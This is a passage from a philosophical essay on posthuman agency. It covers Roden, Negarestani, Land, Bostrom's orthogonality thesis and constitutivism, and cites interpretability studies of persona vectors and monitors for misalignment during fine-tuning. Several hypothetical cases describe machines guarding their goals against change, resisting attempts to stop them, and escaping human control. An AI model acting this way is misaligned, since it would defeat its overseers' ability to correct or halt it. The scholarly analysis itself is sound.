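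Whether an agent can be interpreted also depends on how often it changes. No interpreter could understand an agent that reorganised itself completely every second, but if it did so only once a year, a linguist would have months to work out what it meant. Both agents are hyperplastic by Roden's definition, so hyperplasticity alone does not make an agent uninterpretable.

### The Agenda

Roden supposes that each hyperplastic agent would have what he calls an Agenda to guide its alterations. These must not kill the agent or destroy its hyperplasticity, and they must achieve whatever else is on the Agenda. If his argument is right, the Agenda cannot include psychological aims such as enjoying milk, because the agent could not tell which alterations would achieve them. It could include only conditions that the agent could infer from its physical make-up.

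An agent with such an Agenda still has goals, even if they all concern its own wiring. Suppose one of them is to keep a certain pathway disconnected. If the agent represents an alteration as reconnecting the pathway and makes it anyway, it fails in much the same way as a traveller who intends to catch the last train but stays in the café. If its Agenda required the pathway to be both connected and disconnected, no alteration could satisfy it. Means-end rationality and a form of consistency therefore apply to the agent. It also seems to have propositional attitudes, since "this pathway is disconnected" is a proposition and the agent acts to make it true.

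Roden could deny that the Agenda consists of attitudes, just as we can say that a thermostat has a setting without saying that it wants the room to be warm. The agent might also identify its own states only by their location and effects, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests researchers could do with states of a language model that no human concept fits. But Roden describes hyperplastic agents, unlike thermostats, as planning their own alterations, which means comparing changes they have not yet made and choosing between them by their likely results. Dennett would call the states that make this possible beliefs and desires. Davidson might not, but the agent would do worse by its own Agenda if it chose alterations that defeated that Agenda, so the instrumental version of the norm still applies.

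These problems would defeat the example as a proof that uninterpretable agents are possible, but Roden later offered it only as a useful warning. It is still a reminder that our usual ways of understanding people depend on people changing slowly.

### Altered language models as a partial test

How much a system can change before old generalisations about it fail is partly an empirical question. Researchers can alter any of the numbers inside an open language model and test whether the same internal states still correspond to the same psychological descriptions. These experiments had other aims, so applying their results to Roden's premise is an inference. The models do not choose their own alterations, traits such as sycophancy are not beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs.

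One line of research uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. To find the persona vector for a trait, researchers prompt the model to display the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding a positive multiple of this vector to the model's activations should strengthen the trait.

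*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried this with 53 traits in two open models, using an AI judge to score how strongly each answer displayed the trait. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits counted as steerable, meaning that the model showed them only weakly at first and adding the vector raised the average score by at least ten points out of a hundred. Another 24 were strong from the start and hardly changed, and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 traits were steerable, 29 were already strong and five resisted. That model also refused to produce the examples needed to make a vector for "evil". These figures are approximate, because the judge was gpt-oss-20b itself and the experiment did not compare persona vectors with random ones.

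Combinations of vectors were harder to predict. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits came through strongly, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below the scores they had reached alone. All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Of the other 80 steerable pairs, 35 combined well and 45 produced one dominant trait, so knowing that two vectors worked separately gave little indication of what they would do together.

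Roden expects a self-altering agent to have this kind of difficulty. But the experiment also produced a new rough generalisation, that two traits never spoil each other if the model already shows one of them strongly. An agent that kept studying itself could learn many rules like this.

Some regularities also survive a great deal of change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in the training of the language model OLMo-3-7B still strengthened the intended traits when researchers added them to the finished assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a hypothesis that might help explain this stability. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, may mostly move it along persona directions it already has. If so, experiments on fine-tuned models are evidence about systems that move within a stable structure,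 and much weaker evidence about an agent that replaces that structure.

Internal readings can also show whether fine-tuning has made a model dangerous. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured seven trait directions in four open models during fine-tuning. They tested their monitors on 468 saved versions of the models from three held-out sets of training data. The monitors missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the others. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes changed the readings a lot too, but the pattern across all seven still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

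However, the same internal change can affect behaviour differently in different conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the same internal readings on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. He fine-tuned it on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the proportion of answers that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would turn down resources or influence it did not need, using 30 questions with six wordings each.

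As the proportion of harmful answers rose, the internal readings moved steadily. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful and the model answered without reasoning first, it turned down the extra resources 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. When it reasoned first, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. As with Davidson's hedged laws, the internal change predicts the behaviour only if other things are equal, and whether the model reasons first is one of those things. An agent that knew this about itself could allow for it, but one that kept changing how it reasoned would have to keep discovering new exceptions.

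### Translating activations into words

Persona vectors cover only the traits that researchers think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general method that turns activations into ordinary text. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. The rebuilt activations captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the originals, whereas always guessing the average activation would capture none.

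Researchers tested whether descriptions of a model's activations were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

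According to Roden, a hyperplastic agent could not start from a description of the mental state it wanted and work out which physical change would produce it. The rhyme experiment did something quite similar, though unreliably and without strict laws.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing line 2 by using these translators on models that had changed since the translators were trained. They tried translators for four open models on 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, every one trained to conceal a different secret word. For three of the four models, the translators preserved about as much information as before, or more. For the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the share of variation captured fell by 24 to 39 percentage points on prompts that brought out the new behaviour. They also found that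 a translator for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which developers had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it code.

Rough generalisations therefore survived most of the light alterations but failed after the heaviest one, as Roden would predict. However, researchers could train a new translator for Qwen2.5-Coder. A hyperplastic agent would be permanently uninterpretable only if it changed faster than anyone, including the agent itself, could learn to interpret it again.

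It is unclear how much these translations tell us about a model's psychology. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for correctly explaining what it does. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second part could be false without lowering the score.

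*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to take this worry seriously. It describes a translator whose descriptions quoted, on average, about eleven consecutive tokens of the original text. The translator captured about 80 per cent of the variation, but the last twelve tokens of the text alone captured 64 per cent. A description could therefore score well mainly by repeating what the model had just read.

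The rhyme experiment is better evidence than these scores because it changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description to say that even numbers would lose the model points instead of earning them, and the model's answers changed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state behind this change could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to give certain answers. So the experiments show useful regularities between internal states and behaviour, but not that those regularities are about beliefs.

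*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment that is more like self-alteration, in which researchers fine-tuned several models to predict their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour they were learning to predict. Llama changed the most, and its predictions partly described the model it had been before. Gemma changed very little, and its predictions fit its new behaviour almost as well as its old behaviour. A hyperplastic agent that rewired itself to gain self-knowledge could have the same problem as Llama. Gemma's result suggests that such an agent might do better by making small changes and checking itself after each one.

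### Functional autonomy

If we could not attribute beliefs or desires to a hyperplastic agent, we would need another reason to call it an agent. Roden proposes functional autonomy, which is a system's ability to use the world to keep itself going while becoming useful to other things in turn. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, while getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. A review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as an attempt to separate the idea of agency from human psychology, so that even non-living things could be agents.

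Agents in this sense need not have beliefs that could contradict one another. A bacterium that swims towards food, for example, has some functional autonomy. But the definition may be too broad. A hurricane sustains itself for days by drawing heat from the sea, and its rain fills reservoirs, yet few people would call it an agent. The obvious way to exclude hurricanes is to require that an agent pursue goals and adjust its behaviour when obstructed. Anything that meets this requirement can choose good or bad means to its goals, so at least the instrumental norm applies to it.

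Hyperplastic agents cause a different problem for the definition. An animal maintains itself by keeping its temperature and other conditions within certain limits. Roden asks why posthumans should have fixed limits at all. A hyperplastic agent could replace any of its parts and change how all of them worked. Only its hyperplasticity would last, so it is unclear what the agent would be maintaining.

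### Agents that nobody could recognise

Hyperplastic agents raise again Roden's dilemma about unrecognisable agents, which he presents as a dialogue between Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla accepts that unrecognisable agents could exist, but Charybdis objects that a concept cannot cover things to which nobody could apply it. Roden replies to Charybdis that our current practice of calling things agents is little help in thinking about a future that may contain no humans.

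The Scylla and Charybdis views both treat recognising an agent as more or less the same as interpreting it, but recognising one can be much easier. Suppose something kept diverting electricity to itself and found a new way round every attempt to stop it, although its physical structure never looked the same twice. We would have strong evidence of an agent, even if we could not attribute any belief to it beyond what its resistance implied. This fits the Scylla view that there could be agents we do not understand, and it also provides a way to apply the concept of an agent on the Charybdis view.

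The evidence here is that the thing pursues a goal by effective means, so an agent we recognised this way would not be completely free of our norms. Roden could still insist that some agents might leave no such evidence. But if something neither pursues goals nor maintains itself in any way we could detect, it is hard to see what calling it an agent would mean.

### Whether posthumans can be judged in advance

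Roden thinks that we cannot judge the value of posthuman lives until we make posthumans or become them, and he calls this an ethical impasse. A society would want to decide together beforehand whether to create posthumans, but it could get the knowledge it needed for that decision only by creating them. Creating them could also change who takes part in such decisions and the standards they judge by.

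The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay says that posthumans might be agents without being moral agents, and might be too strange for us to include in our moral community. It criticises Roden for paying too little attention to the difference between agents and moral agents. Roden borrows a Kantian account of autonomy on which beings that reflected and deliberated better than us might also be more moral. The reviewer objects that morality also involves motivation and emotion, which a being could lack however well it deliberated.

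Roden has two replies to the case for precaution. First, he says it assumes more control than we have. Advances in one technology speed up others in ways nobody can foresee, so we may already be developing the technologies that will lead to posthumans and only realise it afterwards. The only certain way to prevent this would be to stop all technological progress, which the reviewer considers unrealistic and probably undesirable. Second, Roden says that what looks like a moral danger to us could be "an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being" that we do not yet know about.

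The reply about control shows that precaution might fail, but not that it is pointless. Fire regulations save lives even though nobody knows which building will burn next. If becoming posthuman means becoming able to act independently of the Wide Human, as Roden's own theory holds, then people can watch for this by monitoring how far machines can obtain their own power, repair themselves and change their own workings. They could slow or stop particular projects without stopping all technology.

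Roden's appeal to opportunity is weaker still. If we know nothing about the value of posthuman lives, we have no more reason to expect something wonderful than something terrible. A society that decides to wait can usually change its mind, but one that creates powerful agents outside its control may not be able to undo it. By waiting, people might lose the benefits of new technology or miss a chance that does not return. Still, when we don't know how an action will turn out and can't reverse it, we usually have reason to be careful.

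We can also judge some things about posthumans without understanding their lives from the inside. For example, we can ask in our own terms whether they would kill people or take the land and energy that people need. The answer might be uncertain, but we could give one before posthumans existed.

Making or becoming posthumans probably would not settle their value either. Making one kind of posthuman would tell us little about the others, and someone who became posthuman might judge the change by standards that the change itself had given her. Roden recognises this difficulty and quotes the philosopher Steven Shaviro, who asks how we can judge forms of knowledge that undermine the norms we use to judge them. The difficulty is especially serious for hyperplastic agents, whose approval would be very poor evidence because they could easily remove any regret about becoming hyperplastic.

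## Whether general intelligence requires giving reasons and sharing ends

Roden thinks that descendants who left human nature behind might also leave behind reasoning as we know it. Rationalist inhumanists agree that human nature can change almost without limit, but they deny that this would do away with reason. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Wolfendale uses the name "rationalist inhumanism" for a project he shares with Reza Negarestani, Ray Brassier and Benedict Singleton. They hold that posthumans could have bodies, senses and customs unlike any we know, but that any posthuman with general intelligence would still have to give reasons and answer to them. Negarestani adds that such a mind's goals would also be open to argument.

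### Reason without human nature

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (e-flux, 2014), Negarestani treats being human as a commitment that people have to keep working out. Sapience is what matters to him, and sapient creatures can revise their picture of themselves. In *Part II* (also in e-flux), he argues that people who follow this commitment through may end up with something that barely resembles the humanity they started from.

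As Roden explains it, Brassier holds that a system is free if it acts on rules that it can also represent and change, and that it needs a language to make those rules explicit. He denies that a free act is the uncaused act of a sovereign self. Anything that could represent and change its own rules in this way would be free, whatever its body was like. Brassier therefore sees no sacred limit to re-engineering ourselves and our world, as long as we do it on a more rational basis.

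Wolfendale explains why reason might be more than just another human trait. Most living things, he says, solve only the problems they evolved to solve. A plant's roots search efficiently for water, but the plant has no representation of the soil, only hormonal signals that control where the roots branch. Many animals combine information from their senses into a single model of their surroundings, but the model covers only the kinds of things their ancestors had to deal with. Our feel for weight is similarly limited, since it works only in the Earth's gravity. Physicists define mass by its relations to force and acceleration, which lets us work out how objects will behave on the Moon. Wolfendale calls this "un-framing" a problem.

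The name alludes to the frame problem in artificial intelligence. Programmers who tried to write down everything a machine must know to cook an omelette found that they also had to tell it what to ignore, such as changes in the weather, which do not stop eggs from setting. A practised cook avoids this difficulty because she cooks by habit, without considering the weather. Language creates the difficulty because any sentence might be relevant to any other, but Wolfendale thinks this is also its great advantage, since a creature that can state the assumptions behind its habits can change them. He concludes that reason arose in humans together with language and technology, but that it could also exist in "entirely alien somatic forms".

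This is a plausible account of what language has done for us. But it depends on a format for thought in which anything can be connected with anything else, and Wolfendale assumes that this format must be a public language with social norms. A private code might be just as flexible. Language models can now discuss omelettes and the weather although nobody wrote out the assumptions for them, and they learned this largely from human text. That fits Wolfendale's view that language carries general knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a mind could become general without language.

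### Necessary and contingent conditions

In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with at least all the abilities of a human agent, should mirror humans or diverge from them. His answer depends on what "human" means. AGI should diverge if the word refers to a particular kind of body or way of experiencing the world, but it has to mirror us if the word refers to abilities such as revising oneself, weighing values, acting on objective knowledge and negotiating or even plotting with others, because those abilities are what make an intelligence general.

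Negarestani criticises researchers who hope to build a general intelligence by combining simple abilities that are common in nature, such as prediction and problem-solving. These researchers believe they have escaped the human model, but he thinks they are especially likely to bring in human quirks unnoticed, because they have stopped asking which features of our thinking are quirks. He also warns that copying our abilities is not enough, since we could easily copy the accidents of our experience along with them. He wants a second project to identify those accidents, which might come from our nervous systems, natural languages or cultures.

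Negarestani's main example is time. We experience time as running from past to future, and the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain why entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in that direction. Yet Boltzmann's statistical reasoning alone gives as much reason to expect higher entropy in the past as in the future. To get an increase only towards the future, he assumed that the velocities of two particles are unrelated before they collide but not afterwards. Negarestani thinks this assumption brought a feature of human experience into physics. He concludes that an artificial agent might perceive time very differently from us. Like Roden, he would therefore object to a phenomenologist who treated human time-consciousness as a condition on every mind.

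In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani claims that two conditions survive this kind of criticism. In *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a long review of the book, Le identifies them as sociality and semantics, meaning that a mind needs other rational agents and a public language to share with them.

### Kanzi

Negarestani supports this claim with a thought experiment about building an AGI, whose central character is an automaton named Kanzi, after a bonobo who learned to communicate with artificial symbols. Moynihan (2019) recalls in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* that the bonobo once asked for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and then made himself a dessert.

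Le describes the automaton's education in stages. At first it has sensors, a memory and a few goals, such as staying intact. When a monkey comes out from behind a bush and approaches a black monolith, the automaton has no concept of any of these things and registers only that a fuzzy grey item has moved past another fuzzy item towards a black pattern. It can keep track of where things are and the order of events, and it can anticipate some of what comes next, but it has no idea that things might not be as they seem.

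Negarestani then gives Kanzi a device for making sounds and two companions, Sue and Matata, who can already speak. When they make a certain sound as the grey item passes behind the black one, Kanzi attaches the sound to its own impression of the event as a label. The others also report things Kanzi has not noticed, and sometimes contradict it. It gradually learns that the same impression could have had several causes and that how things look from its position may differ from how they are.

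A language requires more than labels. An animal's alarm call may occur when predators are present, but it does not tell the others which predator is coming or from where. To acquire a language, Kanzi has to learn separate sounds that it can combine, and then the rules for which claims follow from which. If Kanzi calls something red and Sue says that it is red mixed with blue, Kanzi can accept the correction only by calling the thing purple and giving up some of what it had inferred. Kanzi is then taking part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

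Sue and Matata can already do everything that Kanzi has to learn, so their lessons explain how a newcomer could join a community of reasoners but not how such a community could begin. Negarestani suggests that a group of automata could settle on a small set of sounds to combine. That might give them the materials for a language, but they would still need rules about which claims support or exclude which others, and Brandom has already had difficulty explaining where such rules come from.

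### The criticism of Roden

Negarestani uses the same framework to criticise Roden's disconnection thesis and more familiar predictions about hostile superintelligence. According to Le, he thinks such accounts describe machines as running their own affairs, changing their values, organising their pursuit of goals and improving themselves, as if these abilities came automatically with enough computing power. Each ability requires self-knowledge. To improve itself deliberately, for example, a machine must represent its current state, its goals and what would count as an improvement. Negarestani compares accounts that leave this out to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. He believes that anyone who tried to explain how machines could have these abilities would end up appealing to language and other speakers.

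The first half of this criticism is fair, because Roden's hyperplastic agent plans changes to itself and so has to represent itself somehow. But the second half does not follow. A machine could store a complete diagram of its own wiring, predict how each possible change would affect its score on some test, and make the changes that raised the score. It would know a good deal about itself without ever having talked to anyone. Negarestani could rightly object that the machine has never judged whether the test is worth passing, but a machine could escape human control, repair itself and get steadily more capable without making that judgment.

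Roden also requires much less of posthumans than Negarestani supposes. Disconnection requires only functional autonomy, and a system might have a lot of it without being able to revise its values. Roden never claims that all posthumans would revise their values, though if some did, he would have to explain how.

Roden's discussion of Brassier and musical improvisation suggests a further reply to Negarestani, though Roden does not direct it at him. An improviser cannot take back a note, and she has to respond at once to other players, to equipment and to her own body, none of which she fully understands or controls. Roden argues that if she could represent the whole performance in advance, she would not be improvising, and that an omniscient being could not improvise. He thinks agents in rapidly changing technical systems are in a similar position. If so, a posthuman might change itself skilfully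 while knowing itself poorly. It would still need some self-knowledge, since even an improviser can tell when she has played something she did not intend.

### One route or the only route

If Kanzi's education would work exactly as Negarestani describes, we would know one way to make a general intelligence. To show that every general intelligence needs other speakers, Negarestani would also have to rule out the alternatives, the most obvious of which is a machine with several senses.

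A robot crossing a desert alone might detect water ahead with its camera but dry ground with its radar, then find on arrival that its wheels stay dry. If it has a model of how hot air bends light, it can work out when its camera will mislead it again. Such a robot represents a world that causes its readings and sometimes differs from what they suggest, which looks very much like distinguishing appearance from reality.

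Negarestani might answer that the robot has only conflicting readings and a procedure for choosing between them, with no idea of being wrong. But Sue's sounds are also readings until Kanzi understands them as claims. If Kanzi can learn what an error is from more readings, we need to know why the robot could not learn it from the radar. Negarestani could say that Sue, unlike the radar, is challenging Kanzi and expects an answer. But Kanzi cannot recognise a challenge without already having some grasp of the difference between being right and being wrong, which the conversation was supposed to provide.

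The example of Boltzmann makes Negarestani's position even harder to defend, because if a great physicist could mistake a feature of human experience for a feature of the universe, a philosopher could make the same mistake about conversation. Negarestani and Mackay discussed a version of this worry when the book came out in 2018. Negarestani said that we recognise intelligent behaviour by analogy with our own reasoning, and asked whether we are therefore projecting our own image onto the universe. He complained that AGI research neglected this question, which he thought needed proper investigation, and his own two necessary conditions need the same investigation.

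In that conversation he also separated intelligent behaviour, such as recognising patterns and solving problems, from intelligence proper, which is deciding what to do with a mind's abilities. He argued that accumulating learning algorithms would never produce standards for judging and revising one's own thinking. An appendix to his book, which Le summarises, argues that a general intelligence could not rely on induction alone. Hume pointed out that past regularities do not guarantee future ones, and Bertrand Russell noted that the universe could have begun five minutes ago with all our memories in place. Preferring simple theories doesn't solve the problem, because a false theory may be simpler than the true one.

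These limits on induction are real, but they apply to humans too. Nobody can prove that the universe is more than five minutes old, and people get by without such a proof. A general intelligence needs methods that work, and systems that rely heavily on statistical learning now write software and prove theorems. Negarestani concludes that a mind needs many methods of inquiry, arranged in an order we do not yet fully understand. Le replies that this leaves room for many kinds of mind, since different minds might combine different methods, and some combinations might not include conversation.

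### Bakker and Land

R. Scott Bakker, a novelist and philosopher, attacks how Negarestani separates necessary conditions from contingent ones. Synthetic Zero's *The Rise of the Machines* (2014) introduced readers to his critique, "The Blind Mechanic". Bakker argues more generally that brains have almost no access to their own workings. What we call memory, he writes, is a collection of automatic systems scattered throughout the brain, and conscious thought neglects most of what they do. He regards talk of reasons and norms as a shortcut that lets creatures who cannot see the causes of behaviour get along. Its success in a courtroom or a kitchen gives us no reason to trust it as a guide to what every possible mind requires.

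Negarestani objects that this kind of opponent, whom he calls the "greedy sceptic", claims that we know nothing and then confidently explains how things really are. Bakker need not claim that we know nothing. A psychologist can, without contradiction, give good reasons for thinking that people are often wrong about their own reasons. If Bakker is right about the brain, Roden's doubts about reflection extend from experience to reasoning. They also apply to a philosopher who reflects on human thought and concludes that reasons are dispensable.

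Nick Land is a British philosopher whose work inspired Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008). Land expects technology and capitalism to produce an artificial intelligence that we cannot understand through human concepts. Le thinks *Intelligence and Spirit* is largely an attack on Land, although it never names him. Le defends Land by drawing on the draft of Land's later book about Bitcoin.

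Bitcoin is a digital currency that records every payment in a ledger shared by many computers. If someone tries to spend the same coin twice, the network automatically rejects the second payment. Land sees this as a process that separates the real from the fake without discussion or a judge. Le infers that giving reasons is only one form of intelligence, and perhaps an inferior one.

Bitcoin is a poor example of an automatic check that replaces giving reasons, because people had to give each other reasons to decide whether the check was working. In August 2010 its software accepted a transaction that created about 184 billion new coins, in a system meant to have no more than 21 million. Users recognised the error, developers changed the code, and the network abandoned the version of the ledger that contained the transaction.

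Evolution would have been a better example for Land, since it produced eyes and brains without considering anything. Negarestani could grant this and reply that evolution solves problems without being intelligent. But then he and Land would mostly be disagreeing about the word "intelligent". That would not settle how much a process could achieve without reasons, and neither of them has shown where the limit lies.

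### Whether reason would correct a machine's goals

Negarestani thinks people who fear a malevolent AGI have misunderstood what intelligence is. If a machine can use concepts, draw practical conclusions and govern itself, he writes, its ideals will "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Moynihan agrees, and blames the fear on a habit of treating intelligence as the power to maximise something rather than the power to be correct.

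The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the opposing view in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. His example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would turn the Earth into paperclips if nobody stopped it. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. A machine whose goal was to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long, and a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

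As Moynihan points out, Bostrom defines intelligence in that paper as the "capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding effective means to an end. This definition makes the thesis easy to believe. A program that searches for the fastest way to deliver medicine could use the same search to deliver poison, and making the search more powerful would not change which one it delivers.

Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will suffer as much as anyone. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be extremely good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and so count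 as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Negarestani uses the word "intelligence" differently. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he writes that something nobody could make intelligible would not be intelligence. He wants anything that claims authority over us to remain open to challenge and correction. By this standard, a paperclip machine that could never question its goal would not be intelligent, however well it planned. In return, he accepts that we must not treat a machine as a tool if it can commit itself to norms.

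So both men could be right by their own definitions, but their definitions do not affect which machines could exist. If a machine could outplan everyone on Earth, failing Negarestani's test would not make it much safer. The important disagreement is over whether a machine could become very good at planning without also becoming able to question its ends, and what would happen if it did question them.

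Negarestani's view has some merit here. Planning well involves asking whether a method is worth the effort, and a machine that can ask this about every method might easily ask it about its final goal. Goals also depend on concepts, and concepts change as a mind learns. If a machine with the goal of collecting as much weight as possible discovered that objects weigh less on the Moon, it would have to decide whether it had cared about weight or mass all along, and its original instructions might not specify which. A machine that learns about the world therefore can't always leave its goals unchanged.

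But a goal that can change may not change in the right direction. When the paperclip machine considers whether to keep making paperclips, it has to judge by the standard it has, which is the number of paperclips. Bostrom adds that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change, since a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would probably make fewer of them. The machine might learn a great deal from our arguments and still keep its goal.

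Land rejects the orthogonality thesis because an agent needs intelligence to achieve any goal. According to Land, pursuing any goal therefore means pursuing intelligence, and intelligence is what every agent really wants. Le concludes that a fully reflective AGI would realize that the goals people gave it are not what it really wants, and would put all its effort into improving itself.

In his 2025 essay, Negarestani replies that needing oxygen to write does not mean that oxygen is what he really wants. This is a decisive objection to Land's inference. Bostrom also expects most advanced agents to improve their own intelligence, but only as a means, so the paperclip machine would stop improving itself when further improvement would reduce the number of paperclips it could make. An agent could come to love a means for its own sake, as misers love money, but wanting an end does not logically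 require this.

Land also argues that minds which improve themselves will out-compete minds which do not. Negarestani answers that winning a competition is not the same as being justified. He is right, but anyone predicting what posthumans will be like still has reason to care which minds win. His own view is also closer to Land's than this disagreement suggests. According to Le, Negarestani holds that intelligence ought to improve itself, and differs from Land mainly in thinking that what counts as improvement is a matter for argument.

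### Korsgaard on the norms of agency

A rationalist could try to derive norms from agency itself to show that reason constrains ends as well as means. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard takes this approach, called constitutivism, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009).

Suppose the traveller feels like staying in the warm café. Because she is self-conscious, she can step back from this urge and ask whether it gives her a reason to stay. Korsgaard argues that she can answer only by appealing to a principle, and that her principles express a conception of who she is. If she thinks of herself as a mother who has promised to be home, for example, she has a reason to leave. If she did whatever her strongest urge prompted at each moment, there would be no difference between her acting and her urges causing her movements. To act at all, she has to unify herself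 under principles that she could also apply on other occasions.

Korsgaard compares this with building a house. Part of a house's purpose is to provide shelter, so one that lets in the rain is bad by a standard that comes with being a house. Similarly, she thinks an action that fails to unify the agent is defective as an action. Her norms of action include taking the means to one's ends and Kant's requirement to act on principles that one could will as universal laws.

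Korsgaard's conclusion about ends goes further. The traveller could stop thinking of herself as a mother, a citizen or a friend, but as a reflective creature she needs some conception of herself in order to have reasons. Korsgaard infers that anyone who values anything must value their own reflective nature, which she calls their humanity. She also argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so anyone who values their own humanity is committed to valuing everyone else's. If she is right, a paperclip machine that reflected on its reasons would be committed to valuing us.

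The argument is much more convincing at the start than at the end. An agent does need some unity, because a creature that changed direction with every impulse would finish nothing. But a machine could apply the principle "make as many paperclips as possible" with perfect consistency. It could value its ability to reflect only because reflection helps it make more paperclips. The claim that reasons must be public relies on Wittgenstein's remarks about language, and Brandom's difficulties suggest that those remarks are not enough to support it.

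### Shmagents

David Enoch made a more general objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming at unity, someone might reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", a being that resembles an agent in every other way but lacks that aim. Enoch compares agency with chess. Perhaps nobody counts as playing chess without trying to checkmate their opponent, but this gives a person a reason to try for checkmate only if they have a reason to play. Likewise, the norms of agency give a person reasons only if that person has a reason to be an agent.

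The usual reply is that people cannot give up agency the way they can give up chess. Luca Ferrero, in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009), observes that we take part in every other activity as agents. Even someone who asks why she should be an agent is looking for a reason, and so is already acting as an agent. A shmagent therefore can't raise Enoch's question and remain a shmagent.

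Enoch answered that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. He also pointed out that an ordinary agent, not only a shmagent, can raise his objection by asking why the aims that make her an agent should have any authority over her. People disagree about who wins this exchange. I suspect Ferrero's reply is more persuasive to someone who already cares about having reasons.

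The reply works only on those who ask the question, though, so it does not apply to a posthuman shmagent that never demands a justification. Such a shmagent might go on building power stations and defending them. Showing that a questioner cannot coherently opt out of agency leaves open whether something outside agency could be powerful, organised or dangerous.

Like anything that pursues goals, the shmagent would still need to take effective means to them. So it is a believable posthuman only if it gives up Korsgaard's richer norms and keeps something like instrumental rationality.

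### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street defends roughly this separation between the two kinds of norm. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), she argues that something is a reason for an agent if it follows from the agent's evaluative standpoint, meaning everything the agent values taken as a whole, together with the other facts. On her view, reasons do not exist independently of such standpoints, and different standpoints can generate different reasons.

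Street agrees with Korsgaard that valuing has constitutive norms. If the traveller says that getting home matters to her and knows that she must leave now to get there, but sees no reason at all to leave, then getting home does not really matter to her. But Street denies that such norms settle what anyone must value. She calls her position Humean, in contrast to Korsgaard's Kantian one. In a 2009 paper she defends Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. She argues that we find him absurd partly because we have not imagined him in enough detail, and that if his values were coherent, he would be making no mistake. She accepts the same conclusion about a perfectly coherent Caligula whose highest aim is to make others suffer.

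On this view, Negarestani's claim about correction is partly true. The paperclip machine could be wrong about its own reasons. If it planned to melt down a factory, we might persuade it that the factory would produce more paperclips than the scrap would. But suppose it understood that its plan would kill everyone and still saw no reason to stop. If its values were coherent, Street would have to say that it had overlooked nothing, even though we would have excellent reasons of our own to stop it.

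Many philosophers, including Parfit, think that agony gives anyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they value. If they are right, a machine indifferent to agony would be making a terrible mistake. But it still might not care, and the mistake would not make it any worse at planning, so Bostrom can leave open whether such reasons exist.

How far argument could change a machine's ends therefore depends heavily on the values it starts with. A machine trained on human writing might share enough of our values for an argument about cruelty to move it, as such arguments sometimes move us. Posthumans whose ancestors had been designing one another for a hundred generations might share almost none of our ends, even if they reasoned as carefully as Negarestani would want.

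## Whether incoherent agents must lose

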